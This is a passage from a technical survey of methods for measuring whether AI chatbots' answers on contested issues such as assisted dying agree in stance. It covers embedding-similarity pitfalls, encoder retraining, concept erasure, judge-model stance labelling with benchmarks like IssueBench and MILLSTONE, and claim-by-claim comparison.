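None of these studies tests whether shared hedges, disclaimers or refusal phrases make two answers score as more similar. Qiu and colleagues came closest when they measured stock openings, but an opening like "Sure!" is much shorter than a typical disclaimer and expresses no caution. Their comparison of 18 models also excluded refusals, as did the study by Krishnappa and colleagues.

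An older, undated experiment by Arthur, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, used BERTScore to compare answers from GPT-4 and other models of that period with one stock sentence saying that an AI language model has no personal opinions, emotions or beliefs. In the published examples, five answers with disclaimers scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and three without them scored between 0.43 and 0.51. The five with disclaimers answered two questions, one about changing the world and one about love. If they all resemble the same sentence, they may well resemble each other, but the company didn't compare them with each other.

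A shared disclaimer raises word-overlap scores more in short answers than in long ones. Suppose two 20-word answers share five words, which gives them a ROUGE-1 score of 0.25. Adding the same ten-word disclaimer to both means they share 15 of 30 words, and the score doubles to 0.50. For two 200-word answers that share 80 words, the same addition would raise the score only from 0.40 to 0.43.

For embeddings, someone has to run the experiment. A tester could take two answers *a* and *b* with opposite stances, put the same disclaimer *h* in front of both, and measure the change:

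$$\Delta = \cos(h + a,\; h + b) - \cos(a, b)$$

Here $h + a$ is the disclaimer followed by the answer. Any shared sentence might raise the score, so the tester should repeat the measurement with a neutral sentence of the same length. Only a larger increase from the disclaimer would show that the encoder gives higher scores for caution.

### The missing baseline for value questions

Most of these answers have little to do with values. The story questions have factual answers, and typical Infinity-Chat requests are for gift ideas or captions about butterflies. A few requests call for a moral judgement, such as whether athletes' salaries should be proportional to the popularity of their sport, but nobody in these studies labelled which side the answers took. (Researchers have built at least one consistency metric for moral questions, SaGE.) The results therefore show how shared topics and ideas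 affect embedding similarity scores, but not how much a difference in stance lowers them.

A tester could measure that with a baseline of the same kind. For assisted dying, people would label a sample of answers by stance, and the tester would score the agreeing pairs and the opposed pairs separately. Suppose the agreeing pairs had a median cosine of 0.80 and the opposed pairs 0.77, with a wide spread in both groups. A new pair at 0.82 would then be almost as likely to disagree as to agree, although that score would look like near-consensus when compared with the 0.11 for unrelated prompts.

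## Removing style from embeddings

If pairs of agreeing answers and pairs of opposed answers get nearly the same cosine similarity, a tester can try to change the embeddings. The cosine adds a stance part and a nuisance part with equal weight, so shrinking the nuisance part should make stance count for more. Researchers have tried this by retraining the encoder, learning from people's votes which directions to keep, and erasing a known attribute, such as a text's source.

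### Retraining on hard triplets

Blair and colleagues retrain encoders on hard triplets like the ones they use for testing. To explain why this should work, they add a weight λ to the nuisance part of the margin between match and distractor:

$$\Delta_S + \lambda \Delta_T$$

The ordinary cosine has λ = 1, and a score that depends only on stance has λ = 0. They measure ranking errors with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the match scores well above the distractor and grows as it falls below. Averaged over all triplets, the loss is

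$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-(\Delta_S + \lambda \Delta_T)}\right)\right]$$

Their theorem assumes that, among triplets with the same stance parts, the nuisance margin is zero or negative on average, and negative for at least some of them. Hard triplets are built to meet this condition. It then follows that

$$R(\lambda) < R(1) \quad \text{for every } 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

Giving the nuisance part any weight λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 produces a lower average loss than the ordinary cosine, where λ = 1. For example, the earlier triplet about religion in politics has an invented stance margin of 0.10 and nuisance margin of −0.15. At λ = 1 the total margin is −0.05 and the loss is 0.72. At λ = 0.5 the margin is 0.025, which ranks the triplet correctly, and the loss is 0.68. At λ = 0 the loss is 0.64.

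The proof relies on the loss being a convex function of λ. Its slope at λ = 0 is positive because the nuisance part favours the distractor on average, so the loss keeps rising from 0 to 1. The positive slope also means that the loss falls further as λ goes just below 0. At λ = −1 the example's loss would be 0.58, but the score would then reward texts for being worded differently, which is no better than rewarding them for being worded alike. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early.

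For the training data, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote a sample of them as matches and distractors. Training Sentence-T5-XL took only 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one GPU. None of the training texts came from the surveys and deliberations used in the tests.

| Encoder | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after | Natural triplets, before | Natural triplets, after |
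|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 80.0% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 78.7% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 6.3% | 32.8% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 27.4% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

The gains on hard triplets are large, but BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still get most of them wrong. On natural triplets, no encoder gained more than 3.4 points. The retrained sentence-T5-XL ranked statements more accurately than the original for 52% of participants and less accurately for 31%. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.4% in a discussion of Brexit but fell from 69.7% to 65.9% in a survey about chatbot personalisation.

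A score can also mislead even when the ranking is correct. After retraining, the match in the religion triplet scores 0.81 and the distractor 0.79. The match now ranks first, but a tester who looked only at the 0.79 would still think that two opposite opinions agreed.

The theorem doesn't explain the whole improvement. Blair and colleagues also trained on easy triplets, in which the match has nearly the same wording as the original and the opposing text has different wording. The nuisance part favours the match in these triplets, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet training on them still raised accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 71.1%. Presumably the encoder also learned to represent stance more strongly. Accuracy on natural triplets fell slightly, to 64.3%, whereas training on hard triplets made from the same opinions raised it to 68.5%. Training on triplets in which wording and stance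 conflict therefore seems to matter most for real opinions.

Mistakes in the synthetic data do little harm. When the researchers swapped the match and distractor in 10% of the training triplets, accuracy on hard triplets fell by 2.9 points and accuracy on natural ones hardly changed.

### Stance at the expense of topic

Retraining can make an encoder worse at recognising topics. Sparacino and colleagues found this in their search task, where queries ask for arguments that support or attack a claim. They trained encoders on triplets of a query, an argument with the requested stance, and an argument about the same claim with the opposite stance. On held-out data, the share of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results with the wrong stance fell from 39.7% to 2%. But on a validation set written by GPT-5, the share with the right stance on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and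 from 7.5% to 22.6% for another encoder, Instructor-XL.

The researchers call this topical collapse. To investigate it, they deleted one word at a time from the query and measured how much the cosine changed. Before training, words in the claim accounted for 75% of the total change in Qwen's scores, and words in the instruction, such as "supporting", accounted for the rest. After training, the claim's share fell to 64%.

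They suspected the training mix, because the wrong argument in every triplet was on topic. Their remedy has two parts:

- Only a third of the wrong arguments are on topic with the opposite stance. Another third have the requested stance but concern a different claim, and the last third are wrong on both counts.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash writes half of the on-topic opposites by keeping an argument's facts and most of its wording but denying that they bear on the claim. For example, "Many patients are in severe pain, so assisted dying should be legal" might become "Many patients are in severe pain, but that is no reason to make assisted dying legal".

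On a separate test set, the new mix reduced Qwen's off-topic results from 11.7% to 9.8%, and adding the synthetic arguments reduced them to 7.8%. With both changes, 84.5% of results were correct and the remaining 7.7% had the wrong stance, on or off topic. After the original training, 3.9% had the wrong stance on the right topic, so the changes probably made Qwen somewhat less accurate on stance.

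It worked much worse for the other two encoders. BGE-large's off-topic results fell from 20.7% to 8.5%, but its on-topic stance errors nearly doubled to 23.2%. With the new mix alone, Instructor-XL's stance errors rose from 17.5% to 31.4%.

Topical collapse matters less when a tester compares answers to a single question, since both answers are already on topic, but it could distort a comparison that pools many questions. Blair and colleagues ranked statements only within one discussion at a time, so they wouldn't have seen this problem in their tests.

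### Earlier stance-aware encoders

Previous attempts to build stance into an encoder were often tied to one topic or one kind of text. Introne (2023), in *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, wanted to track beliefs about climate change, but all-mpnet-base-v2 gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine similarity of 0.9. He sorted users into believers and sceptics by whose tweets they shared, then retrained a smaller encoder on pairs of sentences from their tweets. If both users were in the same camp, the target was the similarity the encoder already gave. If they were in opposite camps, the version he chose reversed the sign of any positive similarity, so a pair at 0.9 got a target of −0.9.

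After retraining, some clusters of sentences came mainly from sceptics, whereas none had before. But the labels described users rather than individual sentences, so if a believer and a sceptic both tweeted that a wildfire was frightening, the training pushed their sentences apart even though they agreed. The encoder may therefore have learned each camp's vocabulary along with its opinions. All the training and test data concerned climate change.

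Blair and colleagues tested a later encoder, StanceAware-SBERT, which Ghafouri and colleagues released in 2024 to separate opposing opinions, such as loving and hating pineapple on pizza. It ranked 68.1% of natural triplets correctly in a discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, almost as many as the retrained sentence-T5-XL. On the chatbot survey it ranked only 36.4% correctly, well below chance, and its average over all 11 datasets was 58.5%. The original sentence-T5-XL, with no training on stance, averaged 65.2%. The comparison shows that a stance-trained encoder can rank opinions worse than an ordinary one, but it doesn't prove that the stance training was useless, because some of the gap may be due to the underlying networks.

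### Learning a projection from votes

Where people have voted on statements about a topic, a tester can leave the encoder alone and learn which parts of its embeddings predict the votes. Blair and colleagues do this with a matrix *L* that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. For a participant's text with embedding *a* and a statement with embedding *x*, the score is

$$U(a, x) = -\lVert L^{\top} a - L^{\top} x \rVert^2$$

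They fit *L* separately for each dataset so that a participant's approved statements score higher than their rejected ones. Because the score is based on distance, it also avoids the dot product's bias towards firmer statements. In the earlier example of a participant at 0.2, the statement at 0.2 now scores 0 and the one at 0.6 scores −0.16.

The projection ranked 77.6% of natural triplets correctly, compared with 68.6% for the retrained encoder. It also ranked 81.1% of the hard triplets correctly without training on any. With about 50 labelled triplets per topic, it outperformed the retrained encoder on natural data, and the benefit of more labels levelled off at around 1,000. In the religion triplet, the match's similarity rises to 0.99 and the distractor's falls to −0.74.

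These results imply that sentence-T5-XL's embeddings already contain information about stance, since the projection can only weight and combine the encoder's numbers, not add information. Replacing *L* with a small neural network lowered accuracy to 73.5% on natural triplets and 66.5% on hard ones, which suggests that a weighted sum is enough to read out stance. The experiment covers only one encoder, though, and the least accurate encoders may represent stance less clearly.

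The hard triplets are the better evidence for this. On natural data, the projection may partly learn which statements are popular. One abortion survey had only five statements, so test participants rated the same ones as training participants. Votes are also an imperfect label for stance, because people may reject a statement they broadly agree with if it is badly worded.

Combining the two methods further improves accuracy on hard triplets. A projection fitted to the retrained encoder got 87.4% of them right, while natural accuracy was almost unchanged at 78.0%. The researchers think that using votes alone keeps some directions that only correlate with approval, such as a camp's favourite words, and that retraining removes some of them.

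A tester comparing chatbots usually has no votes, but can use stance labels instead. Five answers in favour of assisted dying and five against give 200 triplets, since each of the ten answers can be combined with one of the four that agree with it and one of the five that don't. These would be less informative than 200 triplets from different texts. The tester would also need to check the projection on new answers, because with so few texts it could easily fit a quirk of wording that separates the two groups.

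### Erasing a known attribute

A tester who knows which attribute to ignore, such as a text's language or the website it came from, can use linear concept erasure to remove it from the embeddings. The goal is that no linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, can predict the attribute better with the embedding than without it.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this happens exactly when every group has the same average embedding. German and French texts, for instance, would need to have the same average. Their method, also called LEACE, achieves this while moving the embeddings as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. It works in three steps:

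1. Subtract the overall average *μ* from each embedding, then "whiten" the result with a matrix *W*, which rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the directions in which the group averages differ, and remove each embedding's component along them. With two groups there is one such direction.
3. Undo the whitening and add the average back.

As a formula,

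$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where *P* keeps only the directions in which the groups differ and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested LEACE on ten encoders. In one task, they used a summary of a Swiss court case in German or Italian to search for its counterpart in the other language. One multilingual encoder, E5-large, ranked the right summary first 17.5% of the time before they erased language and 82.6% afterwards. In another, they clustered congressional bills and newspaper articles and compared the clusters with 21 policy topics. Erasing the source raised the clusters' purity, the share of texts that belong to their cluster's main topic, from 0.38 to 0.55 for the encoder that gained most. The erasers didn't noticeably harm performance on unrelated benchmarks.

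LEACE needs a label for every text it is fitted on, and enough texts per label. Fan and colleagues tried to use it to erase the source outlet from embeddings of news articles, but many of the dozens of outlets had only a handful of articles, and retrieval didn't improve.

When comparing chatbots, the tester already knows which model wrote each answer and can use that as the label to erase. This would remove much of each model's house style. But LEACE gives every group the same average embedding, so it would also remove any average difference in stance between the models, which is what the tester is looking for. For example, it would remove the difference between a model that supports assisted dying in 90% of its answers and one that supports it in 10%. It would be safer to fit the eraser on answers to questions with no values at stake, such as how to set up a printer, and then apply it to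 the contested answers. The tester would have to check that each model's style is similar enough in both kinds of answer.

### When style and stance are correlated

The same problem arises with any style that one side uses more than the other. Fan and colleagues assume in their analysis that the unwanted attribute is uncorrelated with the content, and they warn that if the two are correlated, erasing the attribute may distort what remains.

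Suppose an embedding has two numbers, *s* for stance on assisted dying (1 for support, −1 for opposition) and *t* for style (1 for formal, −1 for casual). Half the answers are formal, and 80% of the formal answers support assisted dying, while 80% of the casual ones oppose it. The correlation between style and stance is then 0.6, and LEACE turns *s* into *s* − 0.6*t* and *t* into 0.

| Answer | Stance and style before | Position after erasure |
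|---|---|---|
| Formal, supports | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Casual, supports | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Formal, opposes | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| Casual, opposes | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

Before erasure, the formal supporter was 2 from the casual supporter and 2.8 from the casual opponent. After erasure, those distances are 1.2 and 0.8, so removing style has reversed a correct ranking. If style and stance were uncorrelated, both supporters would land on 1 and both opponents on −1, as intended. In this set-up, the ranking reverses once more than 75% of each style group shares a stance, and at 100%, erasing style also removes stance completely.

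*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses a similar problem in screening job applications, where erasing gender from CV embeddings can also erase information about the applicant's profession. Its method, SPLICE, erases the unwanted attribute but keeps the embeddings' covariance with a chosen label. In principle, that label could be stance.

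SPLICE can't restore everything, however. Holstege and colleagues prove that training a new linear classifier on the erased embeddings, without penalising large weights, gives identical predictions for SPLICE and LEACE, because both remove the same directions and those alone determine how much linear information is lost. The choice of method can matter for a similarity score, which involves no retraining. In the toy example, though, SPLICE doesn't help. It stretches the four positions and moves them to a different line, but their relative distances stay the same, so the formal supporter is still closer to the casual opponent.

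### Erasing without labels

Most differences in style don't come with labels. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the embeddings alone are enough to identify what to erase. One method removes the single direction in which the embeddings vary most. Another sorts the embeddings into clusters and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of labels. The table shows how often a search found the matching document among its first ten results.

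| Documents and encoder | No erasure | Main direction removed | Clusters as labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries in three languages, E5-small | 49.2% | 89.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, E5-small | 62.6% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, MiniLM | 69.7% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 74.9% |

On the Swiss summaries, the clusters worked as well as the true labels because they corresponded closely to the three languages. With MiniLM, the clusters were almost unrelated to the sources, so erasing them achieved little. Erasure can also fail by removing too little. One direction isn't enough to separate three languages, and removing a second raised the Swiss result from 89.7% to 96.8%.

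Even erasure with true labels leaves traces of the attribute. After language was erased from the embeddings of the Swiss summaries, a linear classifier could identify it with an AUC of only 0.58, but a small neural network reached 0.92. Searches improved anyway, so a tester doesn't necessarily need to remove every trace of an attribute to get a better similarity score.

Kiepura and colleagues tested only language and source, not writing style, and didn't examine what happens when the unwanted attribute is correlated with the content. Label-free erasure could be especially risky for answers to a single contested question, because the most prominent clusters may be the two sides of the debate. If they are, the method would delete stance and keep style. Before erasing anything, a tester should read a sample of answers from each cluster to check whether the clusters take different sides.

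## Labelling the stance of each answer

Another way to keep style out of a comparison is to compare the answers' stances instead of their texts. The tester fixes a proposition, labels each answer's stance towards it, and compares the labels. If the proposition is "Assisted dying should be legal", Answers A ("I think assisted dying should be legal") and C ("Terminally ill adults have the right to choose how they die") both get "for". B gets "against", and D, which declines to take a side, gets "no stance". A now matches C and not B, the opposite of what the ROUGE and BLEU scores suggested. The opening that A, B and D share no longer affects the result.

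When two models each answer every question once, their agreement is the share of questions on which their labels match. When they answer each question many times, the tester can compare how often each model gets each label. People can label a few hundred answers by hand. For larger sets, testers use a judge model and check its labels against a sample that people have labelled.

### Six labels for political writing

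The largest test of this kind covers requests for help with writing. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, took 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. In their experiments they combined each issue, in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, with 1,000 of the templates. Eight models from 2024 answered every prompt five times, which produced more than 25 million answers. Each answer gets one of six labels:

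| Label | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Mentions only the favourable side |
| 2, mostly pro | Is about 90% favourable, with a small mention of the other side |
| 3, neutral or ambivalent | Describes the issue, or gives both sides roughly equal weight |
| 4, mostly con | Is about 90% unfavourable, with a small mention of the other side |
| 5, only con | Mentions only the unfavourable side |
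| Refusal | Doesn't engage with the request |

Two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand and disagreed on only 14 (2.8%), which a third settled. They then tried 13 language models as classifiers, each with eight versions of the instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a macro F1 of 0.77 (the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones). The same model scored only 0.62 with the worst version of the instructions. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook pro for con. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised the score to 0.88.

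On the neutrally worded issues, every model gave most of its answers the same label more than 70% of the time. To compare two models, Röttger and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their label shares on each issue. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of shares, then

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p) + H(q)\big) \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

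The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no labels in common. Across all issues, the least similar pair of models had an average divergence of only 0.02, and the researchers call the models strikingly similar.

That is a small number, but it allows for some difference. If one model's answers on an issue are half pro and half neutral, and another's are two-thirds pro and one-third neutral, the divergence is already about 0.02. The formula also ignores the order of the labels, so changing "only pro" to "mostly pro" counts as much as changing it to "only con". It also compares totals instead of individual answers. Two models that each wrote pro answers to half the requests and con answers to the other half would have a divergence of 0, even if they took opposite sides on every request.

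The average also hides a few real disagreements. The differences were by far the largest on China's political system and its internet restrictions. Qwen 2.5 72B, the only one of the large models developed mainly in China, mostly wrote positively about the political system and was often neutral about the restrictions, while the others leaned negative on both.

### The Swedish election of 2026

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used the same six labels before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They collected 107 items, mostly policy propositions from online quizzes that match voters with parties, and combined them with 77 of the IssueBench templates in Swedish. Six models wrote the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them.

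The researchers turned the labels into numbers, from 2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con", and averaged them to get a model's position on each proposition. They left refusals out of the average and reported them separately. For example, when Grok 4.3 wrote about introducing a third legal gender, it got label 1 eleven times, label 2 once, label 3 25 times, label 4 17 times and label 5 20 times, and it refused three times. Its position is

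$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{11 + 1 + 25 + 17 + 20} = \frac{-34}{74} = -0.46$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models' positions over all 107 items using both correlation and average absolute difference.

| Model | Average correlation with the other five | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Claude | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 0.26 |
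| Mistral | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok | 0.63 | 0.35 |

GPT and Grok stand out for different reasons. GPT ranks the propositions much as the other models do but takes weaker positions, and its answers are mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 items. Correlation does not detect this difference in strength, because two models would have a correlation of 1 even if one's positions were exactly half as strong as the other's. Grok has the lowest correlation because it ranks the propositions differently. For instance, its answers were more favourable than the others' to deporting foreign nationals for minor offences and to prison sentences for children.

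The positions themselves are harder to interpret because some of the "neutral" prompts lean to one side. The researchers' own example is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly con answers on any item, although the list includes leaving NATO. The five models other than Grok also averaged +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a change that the researchers treat as conflicting with a third legal gender. These models were probably partly just following the prompt. Comparing models is safer because all six received the same prompts, but some may follow a leading request more readily than others. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones when they published.

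### Forced choices and refusals

A tester can ask the model to pick a side instead of writing an essay. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) did this in *MILLSTONE* with 107 US debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. For each debate, they asked the model to choose position A or position B, using six neutral wordings 15 times each. They used a simple text search to find the chosen letter and labelled any other response, including a refusal, "Other".

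Five models answered the full set. On 26 issues, the share of pro answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between any two models. On 12 issues, at least two models were more than 80 points apart. Claude Opus 4's answers, for example, were strongly against school uniforms, unlike those of all the other models. These differences are much larger than those IssueBench found. That may be partly because the models and issues were different, but a forced choice can also exaggerate a small lean. A model that slightly favours uniforms and one that slightly opposes them might write similar balanced essays and still pick opposite letters every time.

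Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side in 83% of its answers on gun control and 74% of its answers on reparations for slavery, while the other models refused about 0.2% of the time on average. Its measured stance on gun control therefore rests on about 15 of 90 answers. Refusal rates also depend on the prompt. When Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, even an equal number for each side, the refusals disappeared.

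How the tester counts refusals can substantially change the measured agreement between models. Suppose a tester asks two models about ten issues, and one of them refuses on four. On the six issues that both answer, their labels match five times. Agreement is 5/6, or 0.83, if the tester drops the refusals, but 5/10, or 0.50, if the tester counts them as mismatches.

The higher figure is the rate of agreement when both models take a position, and the lower one is how often a user would get the same stance from both. Neither shows what stance the model that refused would have taken. If it had answered all ten questions, agreement could have been anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. Dropping refusals means assuming that the refused questions are like the others, which is doubtful if a model refuses mostly on the most divisive issues. The tester should report both figures and the number of refusals.

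### Asking only whether two answers are on the same side

A stance classifier has to identify which side an argument supports, and that depends on the debate. Same-side classification tries to avoid this by determining only whether two arguments about a topic take the same side. *SAME SIDE STANCE CLASSIFICATION TASK* (Ollinger, Dumani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about abolishing nuclear energy. "Renewables will eventually replace it" and "We should avoid the danger of contamination" are on the same side, though they share almost no words. "It is a cheap alternative to fossil fuels" is on the other side. The hope was that a classifier could learn what arguments on one side have in common without learning the vocabulary of each topic.

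Ollinger and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on pairs of arguments about abortion and gay marriage. It got around 90% right on pairs they had held back, but only 77% on the official test set and 73% when the test topic was new.

Körner, Wiedemann and colleagues (2021), in *On Classifying whether Two Texts are on the Same Side*, found a likely reason for the high scores. When they split the pairs at random, almost every argument in the test pairs had also appeared in training, paired with something else, so the classifier could memorise which arguments belonged together. Its accuracy was 86.6% on these pairs but fell to about 62% on pairs of unseen arguments, whether the topic was familiar or new. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 53%.

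They also wrote 175 difficult pairs by hand, based on 25 arguments about gay marriage. The classifier got 43.4% right, which is worse than guessing. It classified 77 of the 100 opposed pairs as taking the same side, often because the two texts differed by little more than a "not". Like many embeddings, it had mostly learned to recognise similar wording.

Ordinary stance detection has trouble with new topics too. In their 2021 study, Reuver and colleagues trained BERT on seven topics and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each topic. F1 averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.53 for abortion and gun control to 0.69 for cloning. BERT labelled 44% of the arguments in favour of abortion as against it, and labelled only 33% correctly. Some arguments can support one topic and oppose another. For example, "Innocent people will die" is usually an argument for gun control, but against abortion and the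 death penalty.

Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, compared same-side classification with ordinary stance classification. They preregistered their hypotheses and trained small models on 100 examples from each of seven datasets. On new topics, same-side classification seemed to do better, with an average F1 of 0.51 against 0.43. But some of the ordinary stance datasets had three labels, which makes the task harder. Where both approaches had two labels, their scores were practically equal, at 0.54 for same-side and 0.55 for ordinary stance.

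Same-side classification also has practical drawbacks for comparing chatbots. Ten answers require 45 pairwise judgements but only ten stance labels. The pairwise judgements can contradict each other, for instance by putting A with B and B with C but not A with C. The method also has no obvious place for an abstention, because it treats every answer as taking a side.

### How labelling errors distort agreement

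Even a fairly accurate labeller can make two identical models look different. Suppose two answers take the same side, and a labeller choosing between "for" and "against" is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The labels match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Two models that never disagree would therefore seem to disagree on 18% of questions. Errors also hide disagreement, because two opposed answers get the same label 18% of the time. If the true rate of agreement is *a*, the tester should expect to measure

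$$0.82a + 0.18(1 - a) = 0.18 + 0.64a$$

True agreement of 75% would show up as 66%. A tester who knows the error rate can work backwards from the measured figure.

This correction only works if the errors are independent, and they often won't be. If both models use a phrase that the labeller misreads, the labeller will make the same mistake twice and the labels will still match. If only one model uses it, the labels will show a disagreement that isn't there. The tester should therefore check the labeller's error rate separately for each model.

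### How reliable the labels are

Judge models agree closely with one another when answers are clear. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), judges from two model families labelled about 23,000 answers to moral dilemmas and agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. They never gave opposite verdicts, so the few disagreements were about whether an answer took a side.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, and cruder labels can be badly wrong. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) checked a binary label against human grading. Of the 102 answers that the label counted as endorsing an action, human coders graded 39 differently, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed the action. The coders were also inconsistent at times, with an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

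Stance labels are more reliable in bulk than one at a time. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026), three language models scored 6,858 quotations from 210 cognitive science articles. They rated, from 0 to 100, how far each quotation treats certain mathematical models as descriptions of what the brain really does. Agreement was 0.76 on single quotations, but the models' rankings of the articles correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, because many of the random errors cancel out over about 33 quotations per article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored the quotations 4 to 5 points lower than GPT-5.1 did. That difference doesn't cancel out, so a tester should use the same judge for every answer.

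High agreement can also have bad causes. With an earlier version of the instructions, the models agreed slightly more with the expert's labels but placed 99% of the scores at the midpoint of a category. Kucuk and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data may share biases.

### Hedged answers and the neutral label

The three models agreed least about hedged and ambiguous quotations. Their agreement was 0.83 for the two most common categories and 0.14 for the three in the middle. Part of that gap comes from how agreement is calculated, because the common categories are far apart on the scale and the middle ones are close together, but models also do poorly on the middle categories in other studies. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favour" with "against" far less often than Jev, the specialised model under test, but the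 difference was much smaller for errors involving "neutral".

One reason may be that "neutral" covers too much. In that study it included texts that were unrelated to the target, merely informative or too ambiguous to label. Judges may also lean towards it. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) had a judge model revise its first labels, and the revisions tended to change a stance to neutral. This helped on a German dataset about Covid-19, where 80.5% of the texts were neutral, but even there it made the labels for both stances worse.

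This means that stance labels can reflect style as well as values. Suppose two models' answers both support assisted dying, but one model always adds a paragraph on what critics think. On the IssueBench scale, that model's answers would get a 2 and the other's a 1, and a judge that tends to choose neutral labels might give the first model's answers a 3. GPT's many neutral answers in the Swedish study could express the position that both sides have merit, or just reflect a habit of balanced writing.

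*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) partly addresses this by labelling answers in two steps. A judge first decides whether the answer takes a position, presents a position as if it were the neutral or obvious one, or does neither. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as taking a position, because the model offers it as its own assessment. Only answers that contain a position are then scored for stance.

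### What a correct label leaves out

The result may depend on which proposition the researcher chooses. Two models might both support "Assisted dying should be legal" but disagree about whether it should be available to people with dementia. The direction of the wording may also matter. All five models that answered the full MILLSTONE set favoured the pro side on most issues, from 58% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. A tester can check whether the wording affects the answers by also asking about the opposite proposition. Some items don't work as propositions, such as the question "How does AI affect society?", which is one of the 107 items in the Swedish study.

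Labels also capture little about an answer's intensity. The IssueBench scale measures how one-sided an answer is, not how strongly it supports a position. "Legalisation would be a sensible reform" and "Every day without legalisation is a disgrace" would both get a 1, because neither mentions the other side.

Labels also don't record reasons. The two earlier answers that opposed assisted dying for conflicting reasons would both get a 5, so even a perfect labeller would report complete agreement between them.

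## Comparing answers claim by claim

A tester who wants to compare reasons as well as verdicts can split each answer into separate claims, a step known as claim decomposition, and match the claims across answers. The whole comparison has four steps:

1. Split each answer into claims that make sense on their own. "It should be legal" becomes "Assisted dying should be legal".
2. Drop filler such as greetings, transitions and offers of help.
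3. Pair each claim with the claim in the other answer that addresses the same point.
4. Mark each pair as equivalent or contradictory, and mark any claim without a partner as absent from the other answer.

Comparing answers in smaller units seems to help. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, matching answers sentence by sentence agreed with people's ratings of meaning somewhat better than comparing whole answers did, though the sample was small.

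Here are two more invented answers about assisted dying:

- Answer G: "Great question! Autonomy matters at the end of life. Patients need safeguards against pressure. Assisted dying should be legal."
- Answer H: "This is a painful subject. Autonomy matters when someone is dying, and patients need safeguards against pressure. Even so, assisted dying should be illegal."

Without their opening sentences, G and H make three claims each. The claims about autonomy and safeguards match, and the verdicts contradict each other. If *e* is the number of equivalent pairs, *c* the number of contradictory pairs and *u* the number of claims that only one answer makes, then

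$$\text{overlap} = \frac{e}{e + c + u} = \frac{2}{3} = 0.67$$

That looks like substantial agreement between two answers that give opposite advice about the law. Another answer, Answer I, makes the same claims about autonomy and safeguards but gives no verdict. Its overlap with G is also 0.67, although it contradicts nothing in G.

The tester can separate the two cases by subtracting contradictions from matches, which gives a score of $(e - c)/(e + c + u)$. The tester can also give the verdict more weight than the other claims. In the last row below, the verdict has a weight of 3 and every other claim a weight of 1.

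| Scoring method | G and H | G and I |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Matches minus contradictions | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Matches minus contradictions, verdict weighted 3 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

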